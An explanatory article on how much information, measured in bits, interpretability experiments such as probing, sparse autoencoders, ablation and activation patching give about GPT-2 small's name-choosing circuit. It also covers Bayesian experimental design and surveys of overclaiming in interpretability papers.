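# How Much Evidence Interpretability Experiments Give About the Inside of Neural Networks

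## Interpretability experiments and what it means to learn from them

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. Nobody decides beforehand what computation those weights will carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." So researchers run experiments on the trained network's internals, meaning its weights, its activations and the computations that lead from input to output.

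How much researchers learn from an interpretability experiment is separate from how much work it took or how many numbers it produced. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, measures learning in bits, which lets researchers compare experiments that have little else in common. Interpretability papers seldom report how many bits their experiments provide.

An activation is the number a unit in the network produces for a given input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. A researcher with access to the network can record every activation, which no one can do with a brain, and can also overwrite any of them mid-computation to see how the output changes. The common experiments involve recording activations, overwriting them, or both.

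### One sentence and 144 attention heads

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Each of the model's twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block that transforms the information at each position. The heads and blocks all read from the residual stream, a running list of 768 numbers for each position, and add their outputs to it.

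GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how it does this. They named the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name, and generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

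A model could complete all of these sentences correctly by finding the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. But correct answers don't show that the model works this way, or which of its 144 heads are involved. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence. There, name mover heads attend to the earlier names, largely skip "John" because of the signal, and copy "Mary" to the output.

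The circuit has since become such a standard test case that a correct description of it no longer shows that anybody ran an experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and its main groups of heads from the published literature, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### Reading activations: probes and sparse autoencoders

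A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's activations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 name-choosing prompts and recorded the residual stream entering layer 8. The model got 79.7% of the prompts right, where a right answer meant that the first word it produced was the correct name. This is a stricter test than the one above, since Wang and colleagues only required the correct name to outrank the wrong one. The probe, a logistic regression on the 768 recorded numbers, then predicted which prompts the model failed. Given one failed and one successful prompt, it would assign the failed one a higher chance of failure about 93% of the time.

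So layer 8 contains information about the coming failure, but a probe alone can't show whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, and that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property of interest.

It is also hard to see what a probe has found, because the 768 numbers do not each correspond to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem by rewriting each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used an SAE with 24,576 features, 32 for each number in the residual stream. Each feature has a short label written by another language model.

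Feature 17,491 stood out because it was about 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones. Its label concerned cryptographic keys. The prompts varied the object that changes hands, and 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" failed, compared with 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation was that the word "keys" activates a cryptography concept, which then disrupts the choice of name. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the recorded activations, but testing it required an intervention.

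*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), another SAE study of the same task, got results close to the known circuit. It found features that correspond to name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9, counting from zero), both of which Wang and colleagues had identified. The match is looser for the S-inhibition heads, where it lists 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10, while Wang and colleagues list 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence, but probably less than it appears, because the published circuit was already available when the second group matched features to heads.

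### Changing activations: ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the behaviour gets worse, the component presumably mattered. The three common ablation methods remove different things.

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the activation having roughly its usual value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". This average still carries the fact that a name appears in a certain position, but not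 which name it is or that a name is repeated. If they had averaged over the ordinary test sentences, where one name always repeats, the average would have kept the information about repetition. Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the one the component had on a single other input, so the network at least receives a value it really produces.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi zeroed feature 17,491 on the 45 "keys" prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The simple explanation that this feature caused the failures was therefore wrong, at least for that layer.

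The best-known ablation result on this task is stranger. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the ones that write the answer, and the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the job. Someone who had stopped at the 5% would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. With the backups included in the circuit, Wang and colleagues later ran the opposite test: they ablated everything outside the circuit, and the remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's 3.56-logit preference. (Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness.)

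Activation patching generalises the resampling idea. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, describes it as two prompts and three runs. For the name-choosing task, the first run could use "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The second run uses the original sentence, whose answer is "Mary". The third repeats the original sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its value from the first run. If the output shifts towards "John", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers and positions.

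The advantage over plain ablation is control over what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list altered prompts for this very task. Adapted to the sentence used here, three of them are:

| Altered prompt | What differs from "Mary and John … John" | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and John … John | one name | where the network represents the names themselves |
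| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer | the identity and position of the answer |
| Mary and John … Alice | no name repeats | processing that depends on a repeated name |

A null result is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda give cases where that inference fails. Suppose the output needs both component A and component B. Patching A's activation from a sentence where the behaviour works into one where it fails changes nothing, because B is still wrong. Patching either component in the other direction would stop the behaviour, which shows that both matter. If either component is enough by itself, patching one from the failing sentence into the working one changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour. Patching either one from the working sentence into the failing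 one would then show that it matters. The name movers and their backups are roughly in this second situation.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version, path patching, which changes what one component sends to selected later components and leaves its other effects unchanged. They first measured each head's direct effect on the output. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the preference for the right name, while replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which means those two had been reducing it. The researchers then worked backwards, looking for the heads that feed into the ones they had already found.

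### Where the question came from

Before an experiment, a researcher assigns each rival hypothesis a probability, called the prior. The result changes these probabilities, and the new ones are called the posterior. A result that cuts the number of equally likely hypotheses in half gives one bit of information, as much as learning the outcome of a fair coin toss. A result that cuts the number to a quarter gives two bits.

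John Wentworth (2022), in *MATS Models*, applied this way of counting to research training. He was teaching newcomers to AI alignment research in the SERI MATS programme, and he wanted them to ask where their bits come from. The number of possible theories is exponentially large, he argued, and almost all of them are useless, so finding a good one takes a lot of information. Proving some hypothesis true or false, on the other hand, brings "only … 1 measly bit, at most". (The limit holds on average. Confirming a 1-in-64 long shot brings six bits, but that happens once in 64 tries.)

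Suppose a researcher studying the name-choosing circuit already knew that it contains exactly 26 of the 144 heads, and thought every set of 26 equally likely. Identifying the right set would take about 95 bits, and so at least 95 yes-or-no results, before testing what any of the heads does. This figure is calculated from the head counts and is not given by Wang and colleagues. Treating every set as equally likely is too pessimistic, because a real researcher would, for example, expect the heads that write the answer to be in the later layers.

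Wentworth's advice was to stop designing experiments around a single question and look for "a useful way to look at the system", one that would settle the question and might also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. His example from machine learning is the largest singular values of a matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If one value is much larger than the rest, nearly everything passes through a single direction. That answers one question, but the full list of values and directions is relevant to many others. The first path-patching sweep is a good example of this approach. It was a search for heads that affect the output, and it also turned up two that work against the right name, which we would not expect from the find-and-cross-out rule. However, Wentworth reports that the exercise depended heavily on his own feedback about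 whether a proposed experiment was really a way to look at the system, and that it probably needed more work.

*What does it mean that an experiment is high bit?* (Johannes Mayer, 2022) is a short note, which Mayer describes as exploratory, on which part of an experiment the label "low-bit" describes. He proposed that an experiment has three parts: a set-up, the observations the researcher records, and the questions those observations are meant to answer. "Low-bit" usually describes the question. For example, if a researcher trains a network to find out whether its weights come out mostly zero, the question has a yes-or-no answer, but the observation is the entire set of weights, which could answer many other questions. An experiment can also be poor in the other parts, if the set-up produces little of interest or the researcher fails to record it. Sometimes the data could answer more questions,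 but nobody yet knows which to ask.

### Three things people count in bits

Mayer's distinction leaves at least three quantities with the same name. One is the amount of data recorded. Moghadasi and Ghaderi saved the activation of every SAE feature on every prompt, a table of 300 by 24,576 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the table takes up about 236 million bits. This figure describes only the size of the file, which would compress to far less because most SAE features are zero on any given prompt.

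Another is the amount of information that a component carries about some variable, which information theorists call mutual information. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the dominant part of the S-inhibition heads' signal, for example, steers the name movers away from either the first or the second name in the opening clause. Position is therefore a binary variable, as *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) notes, and a component can carry at most one bit about it. The same heads also send a second signal, the identity of the repeated name. With 29 equally likely names, the number on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's list, they can carry up to 4.9 bits about identity. Both limits are calculated from the set-up, not measured. Yet when Wang and colleagues separated the two signals, position had the larger effect on where the name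 movers attend, despite its lower limit.

*Information-Theoretic Evidence*, a reference page on such measurements, cautions more generally that a component can have high mutual information with the task but no causal role, because it never passes the information on. Estimates of mutual information are also unreliable for the long lists of continuous numbers that networks produce.

The third quantity, and the one that matters for judging experiments, is what a researcher learns about a hypothesis: how far the result moves the prior towards certainty. It can be tiny even when the other two are large. Moghadasi and Ghaderi name three explanations that are still possible after the ablation of feature 17,491: the feature is a by-product of the failure and not a cause, several features share the causal role, or the damage happens at an earlier layer. Suppose that these three and the simple explanation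 that the ablation ruled out were equally likely beforehand, and that accuracy would have recovered only if the simple one were true. Ruling out one of the four then gives 0.4 bits. If accuracy had recovered, the experiment would have left only one explanation and given two bits. The priors are invented, but the gap between 0.4 bits and 236 million does not depend much on them.

A result can also provide no evidence on the question at issue. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. The naive circuit fell short of the full model by 0.1 logits, and their own circuit fell short by 0.46. These scores don't support including the backup heads in the explanation, and might even lead a researcher to drop them.

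How much evidence an experiment gives depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is strong evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it gives close to zero bits about which heads detect it, because any other set of heads that detected repetition would have failed in the same way.

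## Calculating how much an experiment can tell us

Researchers can use two quantities to express judgements like the one about repeated names as numbers. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observed result was under two hypotheses. The expected information gain is the average information gained across every result an experiment might produce, so a researcher can calculate it before running the experiment.

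### Entropy, likelihood ratios and expected gain

Suppose hypothesis A gives some result a probability of 80% and hypothesis B gives it 20%. The likelihood ratio is 4, and by Bayes' rule the result $y$ multiplies the odds of A against B by that ratio:

$$\frac{P(A\mid y)}{P(B\mid y)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(y\mid A)}{P(y\mid B)}$$

If we take base-2 logarithms, the ratio of 4 becomes 2 bits of evidence for A, and we can add the bits from independent results instead of multiplying their ratios. *Reference posterior distributions*, a section of a statistics textbook, traces this measure to I. J. Good in 1950.

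Most research questions have more than two possible answers. Entropy measures the uncertainty about all of them at once:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If an answer with probability $p_i$ turns out to be true, the surprise is $\log_2(1/p_i)$ bits, and entropy is the average surprise. Eight equally likely explanations have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of them has a probability of 93% and the other seven have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.56 bits.

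Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, measured the information from an experiment by how much it lowers the entropy of a researcher's beliefs, starting from their prior. A single result can also raise the entropy. A researcher who is 90% sure of A over B has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A result nine times as probable under B as under A brings the odds to 50–50 and raises the entropy to 1 bit. The result provides 3.2 bits of evidence against A but leaves the researcher less certain. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) point out in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that the gain from one result can be negative, but the average over all possible results never is.

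Nobody can know how much information an experiment will provide until it is over, as Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*. A researcher choosing between designs therefore compares their expected information gain, which is the average gain over hypothetical results, weighted by how probable each result seems beforehand.

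There is a convenient way to calculate it. Write $\theta$ for the true explanation and $y$ for the outcome. $H(\theta\mid y)$ is the uncertainty about the explanation that remains, on average, after seeing the outcome. $H(y\mid\theta)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain after learning the truth. We can count the total uncertainty about both in either order:

$$H(y) + H(\theta\mid y) = H(\theta) + H(y\mid\theta)$$

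Moving two terms across gives the expected information gain (EIG) in two forms:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(\theta) - H(\theta\mid y) = H(y) - H(y\mid\theta)$$

The second form is the entropy of the outcome minus its entropy once the truth is known. It is usually easier to use, because it only requires knowing what each explanation predicts. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, lists this form among several equivalent definitions.

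The formula also shows the two ways an experiment can fail. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a baker who wants to know which of four flavourings makes the best cake and has relatives rate the cakes as delicious, bland or abhorrent. The baker learns nothing if the relatives call every cake delicious, because the first term is then zero, or if they answer at random, because the two terms are then equal.

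### Eight explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose researchers have eight equally likely explanations of how a model chooses a name, and exactly one is true. They need 3 bits of information to identify it. The numbers below follow from the formula.

| Test | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy once the truth is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, four explanations predict yes and four predict no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
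| Yes/no, seven predict yes and one predicts no | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Yes/no, split 4–4, wrong answer 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Readout with eight levels, one for each explanation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same readout, showing a wrong level at random 20% of the time | 3 | 1.28 | 1.72 |

Wentworth's limit on yes/no tests follows from the formula, because a yes/no outcome has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

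Researchers get a 7–1 split when they pick a favourite explanation and run a test that only the favourite would pass. One time in eight it passes, and they gain all 3 bits. Otherwise they eliminate one explanation out of eight and gain 0.19 bits. Working through the list this way takes 4.4 tests on average, while three well-chosen 4–4 splits always suffice. Both methods yield 3 bits in total, since the expected gains of successive tests add up if each is calculated from the beliefs held after the earlier tests.

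Noise reduces the information from a test about as much as an uneven split does. Repeating the 4–4 test that errs 10% of the time raises the total from 0.53 to 0.74 bits, so the second run adds only 0.21. More repeats would bring the total closer to 1 bit but never past it, because this test can't distinguish between explanations in the same half. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the general result that when observations are independent once the truth is fixed, each new one is expected to add no more information than the one before.

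The graded readout does far better, even when it gives the wrong level 20% of the time. Many interpretability measurements are graded, including logit differences and faithfulness scores. But a graded scale helps only if the explanations predict different values on it. If all eight explanations predict a faithfulness score of about 90%, measuring it to four decimal places won't distinguish them. Researchers who reduce an error-free eight-level readout to "high" or "low" keep only 1 of its 3 bits of information.

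### What a pass is worth

Researchers often have one explanation and a test that it should pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a true explanation passes 95% of the time and a false one passes 80% of the time. Most false explanations could pass a real test too, because a large enough circuit may reproduce a model's output whether or not anyone has described the circuit correctly.

A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which is 0.25 bits of evidence for the explanation. It should raise a 50% credence in the explanation to 54%. A failure would be much stronger evidence, 2 bits against the explanation, but failures are rare under either hypothesis. At even prior odds, the test's expected information gain is only 0.04 bits.

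Going from even odds to 95% confidence takes 18 independent passes in a row. Passes on sentences built from the same template probably aren't independent, since whatever lets a false explanation pass on one sentence is likely to help it pass on the next.

The pass rate for true explanations contributes little to the problem. If false explanations still pass 80% of the time, raising it from 95% to 100% means that a pass gives 0.32 bits of evidence. Leaving it at 95% and cutting the pass rate for false explanations to 10% increases that to 3.2 bits. So if a researcher reports only that an explanation passed a test, readers can't calculate the likelihood ratio, because they don't know how often false explanations pass.

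### The size of the search

A quarter of a bit might be enough for a researcher to favor one of two explanations that were nearly equally likely, but it helps very little if the researcher still has to find the explanation.

In circuit research, an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another component's input. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Mahale ran thousands of circuit searches on the name-choosing task, and the median circuit had 200 edges.

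If every set of 200 edges is equally likely to be the circuit, naming the right one takes

$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}491}{200} \approx 1{,}750 \text{ bits.}$$

This estimate uses Mahale's counts but does not appear in the paper. If each pass gives 0.25 bits of evidence, a candidate picked at random would need about 7,000 independent passes in a row to have an even chance of being right. A true circuit would also fail one test in twenty, and each failure subtracts 2 bits, so the realistic number of tests is closer to 13,000.

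Allowing a roughly correct answer doesn't reduce the information needed by much. If we accept any circuit with 180 of the 200 edges right, the number of bits needed falls by about 330, to 1,420.

A structured prior, which treats some circuits as more likely than others, helps much more. Under any prior, naming the true circuit takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the prior gave it. Suppose the researcher knows that the circuit runs only between the input, the output and 26 attention heads, but not which 26. Choosing the heads takes the 95 bits calculated earlier. Choosing 200 edges from the at most 1,080 that are then possible takes about 740 more. The total is around 840 bits, less than half the original figure. Listing only the components, without the edges, takes at most 156 bits, one for each of the 144 heads and 12 other blocks, even if the researcher doesn't know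 how many belong to the circuit.

A prior that is only partly right still reduces the number of bits needed. Suppose a quick scan produces a shortlist of 1,000 edges, and the researcher knows that 150 of the 200 are on it. Identifying all 200 edges then takes about 1,140 bits, nearly half of which are needed for the 50 edges that the scan missed.

The search can still succeed because experiments on networks take little compute and can be run in large batches. Testing one randomly chosen edge is an extreme version of the 7–1 split. Only about one edge in 162 belongs to the circuit, so even an error-free answer gives just 0.05 bits on average. Testing all 32,491 edges would still give the full 1,750 bits if each test correctly showed whether its edge belongs. A test may not show this, as when the backup name movers hid the importance of the main ones.

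### If researchers know every weight, what are they uncertain about?

However, researchers already have all of GPT-2 small's weights and can calculate its output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox of the field that understanding "remains elusive" even though observations are exact and experiments are perfectly repeatable.

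In Claude Shannon's theory, which introduced entropy as a measure of information in 1948, anything that can be calculated from known facts has an entropy of zero. Given a precise definition of "the circuit", the known weights determine which edges are in it, so specifying the circuit takes 0 bits instead of 1,750. The weights also determine the result of every experiment, so no experiment provides any information.

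The usual reply is that Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure, because such an observer could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone who can't break the code.

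Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that method $f$ gives to the answer $y$ after seeing the evidence $x$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any available method can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right]$$

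The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over having no evidence:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, V-information is the same as Shannon's measure. With a smaller set, a calculation performed on the evidence can increase its V-information about the answer, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon's measure. Decrypting a message, for example, increases its usable information from almost none to a lot.

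Interpretability experiments plausibly do something similar. A table of ablation results contains only information that was already in the weights, but in a form a person can read. Probes fit the definition directly, because a logistic-regression probe, like the one that predicted GPT-2 small's mistakes from layer 8, estimates how much information is available to an observer who can only use logistic regression.

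*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) limits the observer's knowledge instead. Pimentel and other colleagues had earlier encountered a version of the same problem. Under mild conditions, a language model's activations contain exactly as much Shannon information about grammar as the sentence itself, so it was unclear what a probe could discover. In the new framework, the observer starts with a prior, learns from a limited number of examples, and then makes predictions. The score depends on how well those predictions match the true frequencies, not on how confident the observer is.

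By this measure, information can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell describe an observer who wrongly believes that two unrelated variables tend to match. Take the case where each variable has two equally likely values. On seeing the first, this observer gives a matching value for the second a probability of two thirds. By the observer's own reckoning, that is a gain of 0.08 bits. Scored against the true frequencies, it is a loss of about the same size. (Both figures are calculated here from their formulas.)

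The same thing happened in their experiments, which trained probes to label grammar in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. When labeling the grammatical relations between English words after seeing only a few examples, probes given activations from BERT and similar language models did worse than probes given no activations, because they had fitted accidental patterns in the data. Simpler word representations called fastText didn't cause this problem. With more examples, the information from the BERT-type models became positive.

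The reply works, but it makes the number of bits depend on the observer as well as the network. The figure of 1,750 bits applies to someone who knows only the list of edges and the size of the circuit. A colleague with better software or more experience would have a different figure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept this for uncertainty in general, saying that which part of it counts as reducible depends on the experiments available.

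Neither framework quite fits the study of a single network. Both average over many pairs of evidence and answer, such as many messages and their meanings, but a researcher studying GPT-2 small has one network with one set of weights. To apply the definitions, we have to imagine a population of networks that it might have come from, or else treat the researcher's probabilities as rough substitutes for a calculation that nobody can carry out. Rainforth and colleagues in effect do the second, treating an outcome as random whenever the experimenter can't predict it, even if the process behind it involves no chance.

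*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent answer to the same difficulty. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned from only the rules and a short training algorithm, so according to the classical theories its weights contain almost no information. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. Unlike V-information, it doesn't require a particular question. It therefore doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a given question, as Finzi and colleagues make clear, so it can't replace the expected gain for choosing between eight explanations.

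### When the prior or the list of explanations is wrong

Every figure so far depends on an assumed prior and assumed predictions of the outcomes. Enough evidence will often outweigh a poor prior, but not if the prior gave the truth a probability of zero, as it does when the true hypothesis is left off the list of hypotheses.

The true explanation might be a ninth one that isn't among the eight on the list. Three error-free 4–4 splits have eight possible patterns of answers, and each pattern matches one explanation on the list. Whatever the results, the researchers would therefore keep one explanation and rule out the other seven. The entropy would fall from 3 bits to zero, and they would be certain of a false explanation.

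Researchers might reserve a probability of 20% for "none of these" in case their list of eight explanations is incomplete. Suppose that, if none of the eight is true, all eight patterns of results from three tests are equally likely. After the three tests, the surviving explanation has a probability of 80% and "none of these" still has 20%, so the tests have not changed the probability that the list is complete. A fourth test whose result the surviving explanation predicts would help. Passing it would raise the explanation's probability to 89%, and passing a second such test would raise it to 94%. But anyone who chooses tests by their expected gain over the original eight explanations will never run the fourth test, because only one of the eight is left and the calculated gain is zero.

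Rainforth and colleagues describe the same failure in ordinary statistics. If an experimenter assumes that a relationship is a straight line, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. If the relationship is actually curved, the experimenter keeps measuring the ends and never sees the bend in the middle. A wrong model is more dangerous in designing experiments than in analysing existing data, because it also determines which data the experimenter collects.

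In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) try to add some protection against errors in the experimenter's model. They set up a game between the experimenter and an imagined opponent called nature. Nature changes the process that produces the results to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, but it must keep that process close to the experimenter's model. The experimenter picks the design that is most informative in the worst case.

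The solution has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which expresses trust in the model. The experimenter updates by raising each likelihood to the power $\alpha$:

$$P(\theta\mid y) \propto P(\theta)\, P(y\mid\theta)^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is near 1, this is close to the ordinary Bayes' rule. At $\alpha = \tfrac12$, every result counts for half its usual bits, so the 0.25-bit pass becomes 0.12. The formula also lowers the expected gain for the 4–4 split with 10% errors from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

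But the error-free 4–4 split keeps its full 1 bit at every setting above zero. The method can only change the probabilities of results that are possible under the model, so it doesn't protect an experimenter who wrongly assumes that a test never errs. It also doesn't supply a missing ninth explanation, and the experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ in advance, a judgement that Abdulsamad and colleagues compare to choosing the prior. The method seems most useful when the assumed noise is moderately wrong. When the list of explanations is incomplete, running a few tests that look redundant is probably an easier remedy.

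### Value of information

Expected gain weights all uncertainty equally. Lindley intended this, because he designed the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. When there is a decision to make, some bits are worth much more than others. The value of information is how much an experiment is expected to improve the outcome of the decision.

Suppose that one of the eight explanations would make a model unsafe to release and the other seven are harmless. Releasing an unsafe model costs 100 units, and retraining it first costs 10. With no further evidence, the developer should retrain, because releasing has an expected cost of 12.5. Now consider three tests:

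| Test | Expected gain | Expected cost after the test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the unsafe explanation from the other seven | 0.54 bits | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Splits the eight 4–4 | 1 bit | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the seven harmless ones apart, and gives one of their seven answers at random if the unsafe one is true | 2.46 bits | 10 | 0 |

The costs are invented, but the order of the tests doesn't depend on anything unusual about them. The last test provides the most information but is worthless to the developer, because the chance that the model is unsafe is one in eight whatever the result. The 7–1 split is the best test for the developer, though it is a poor choice for someone who wants to identify the true explanation.

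DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that measures based only on probabilities and measures that also involve a decision-maker's preferences are less distinct than they seem. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues recount that José Bernardo showed in 1979 that Lindley's entropy-based measure is the value of information for someone who must report a probability for every hypothesis and is rewarded with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one. This is a fair description of a scientist with no particular use in mind, but not of the developer, who gains nothing from learning which harmless explanation is true.

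Much interpretability research has an aim between these two, which is to predict what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Rainforth and colleagues note that in machine learning, information about a model's future predictions can similarly matter more than information about its parameters. If four of the eight explanations predict that the model will fail on some new kind of sentence and four predict that it will succeed, then only 1 of the 3 bits is relevant to whether it will fail. A single 4–4 test provides that bit if it separates these two groups. A 4–4 test that puts two explanations from each group in each half is equally informative about which explanation is right, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will fail.

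## What published papers claim and what their methods can support

Interpretability papers seldom give the rival explanations and probabilities a reader would need to work out how many bits of evidence an experiment provided. They do report the researchers' methods and conclusions, and in 2026 several groups compared the two across many papers.

The largest and coarsest survey is *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. In 77% of the papers the main contribution was a new method, and 56% reported testing whether their explanations were faithful to the model. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. The researchers checked 25 of the answers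 by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They used Gemini only to record what papers claim because they didn't trust it to judge whether the claims were sound.

### Pearl's ladder

Comparing a claim with its evidence requires a common scale. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The examples here come from the ablation of feature 17,491.

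| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do A and B occur together? | Is the feature more active on prompts that the model fails? |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does accuracy rise when researchers zero the feature? |
| 3. Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | Would the model have got this particular "keys" prompt right with the feature off? |

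Evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one. For example, the feature was strongly associated with failed prompts, but zeroing it did not prevent the failures.

The third rung, which covers counterfactuals, is less clear for networks than for people. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues leave open when this kind of activation patching answers a counterfactual question, because that depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. They also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on the third rung. For example, showing that a circuit affects the output doesn't establish that it is the only circuit behind a behaviour.

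### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers containing 186 claims about model internals. They assigned each claim one rung for the method behind it and one for its wording. "Correlates with" counts as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third rung.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, copied out the claims and assigned the rungs. The human researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction.

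Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded on a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so tight space in abstracts doesn't explain the mismatch. The rate averaged 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers.

The study also shows which designs are common. About 150 of the claims relied on interventions such as ablation and patching, and 36 on observation alone, which leaves none with a third-rung method. Only an observational claim can have a two-rung gap, so 23 of those 36 claims, nearly two thirds, used the strongest kind of language. (This share is calculated from the study's counts.)

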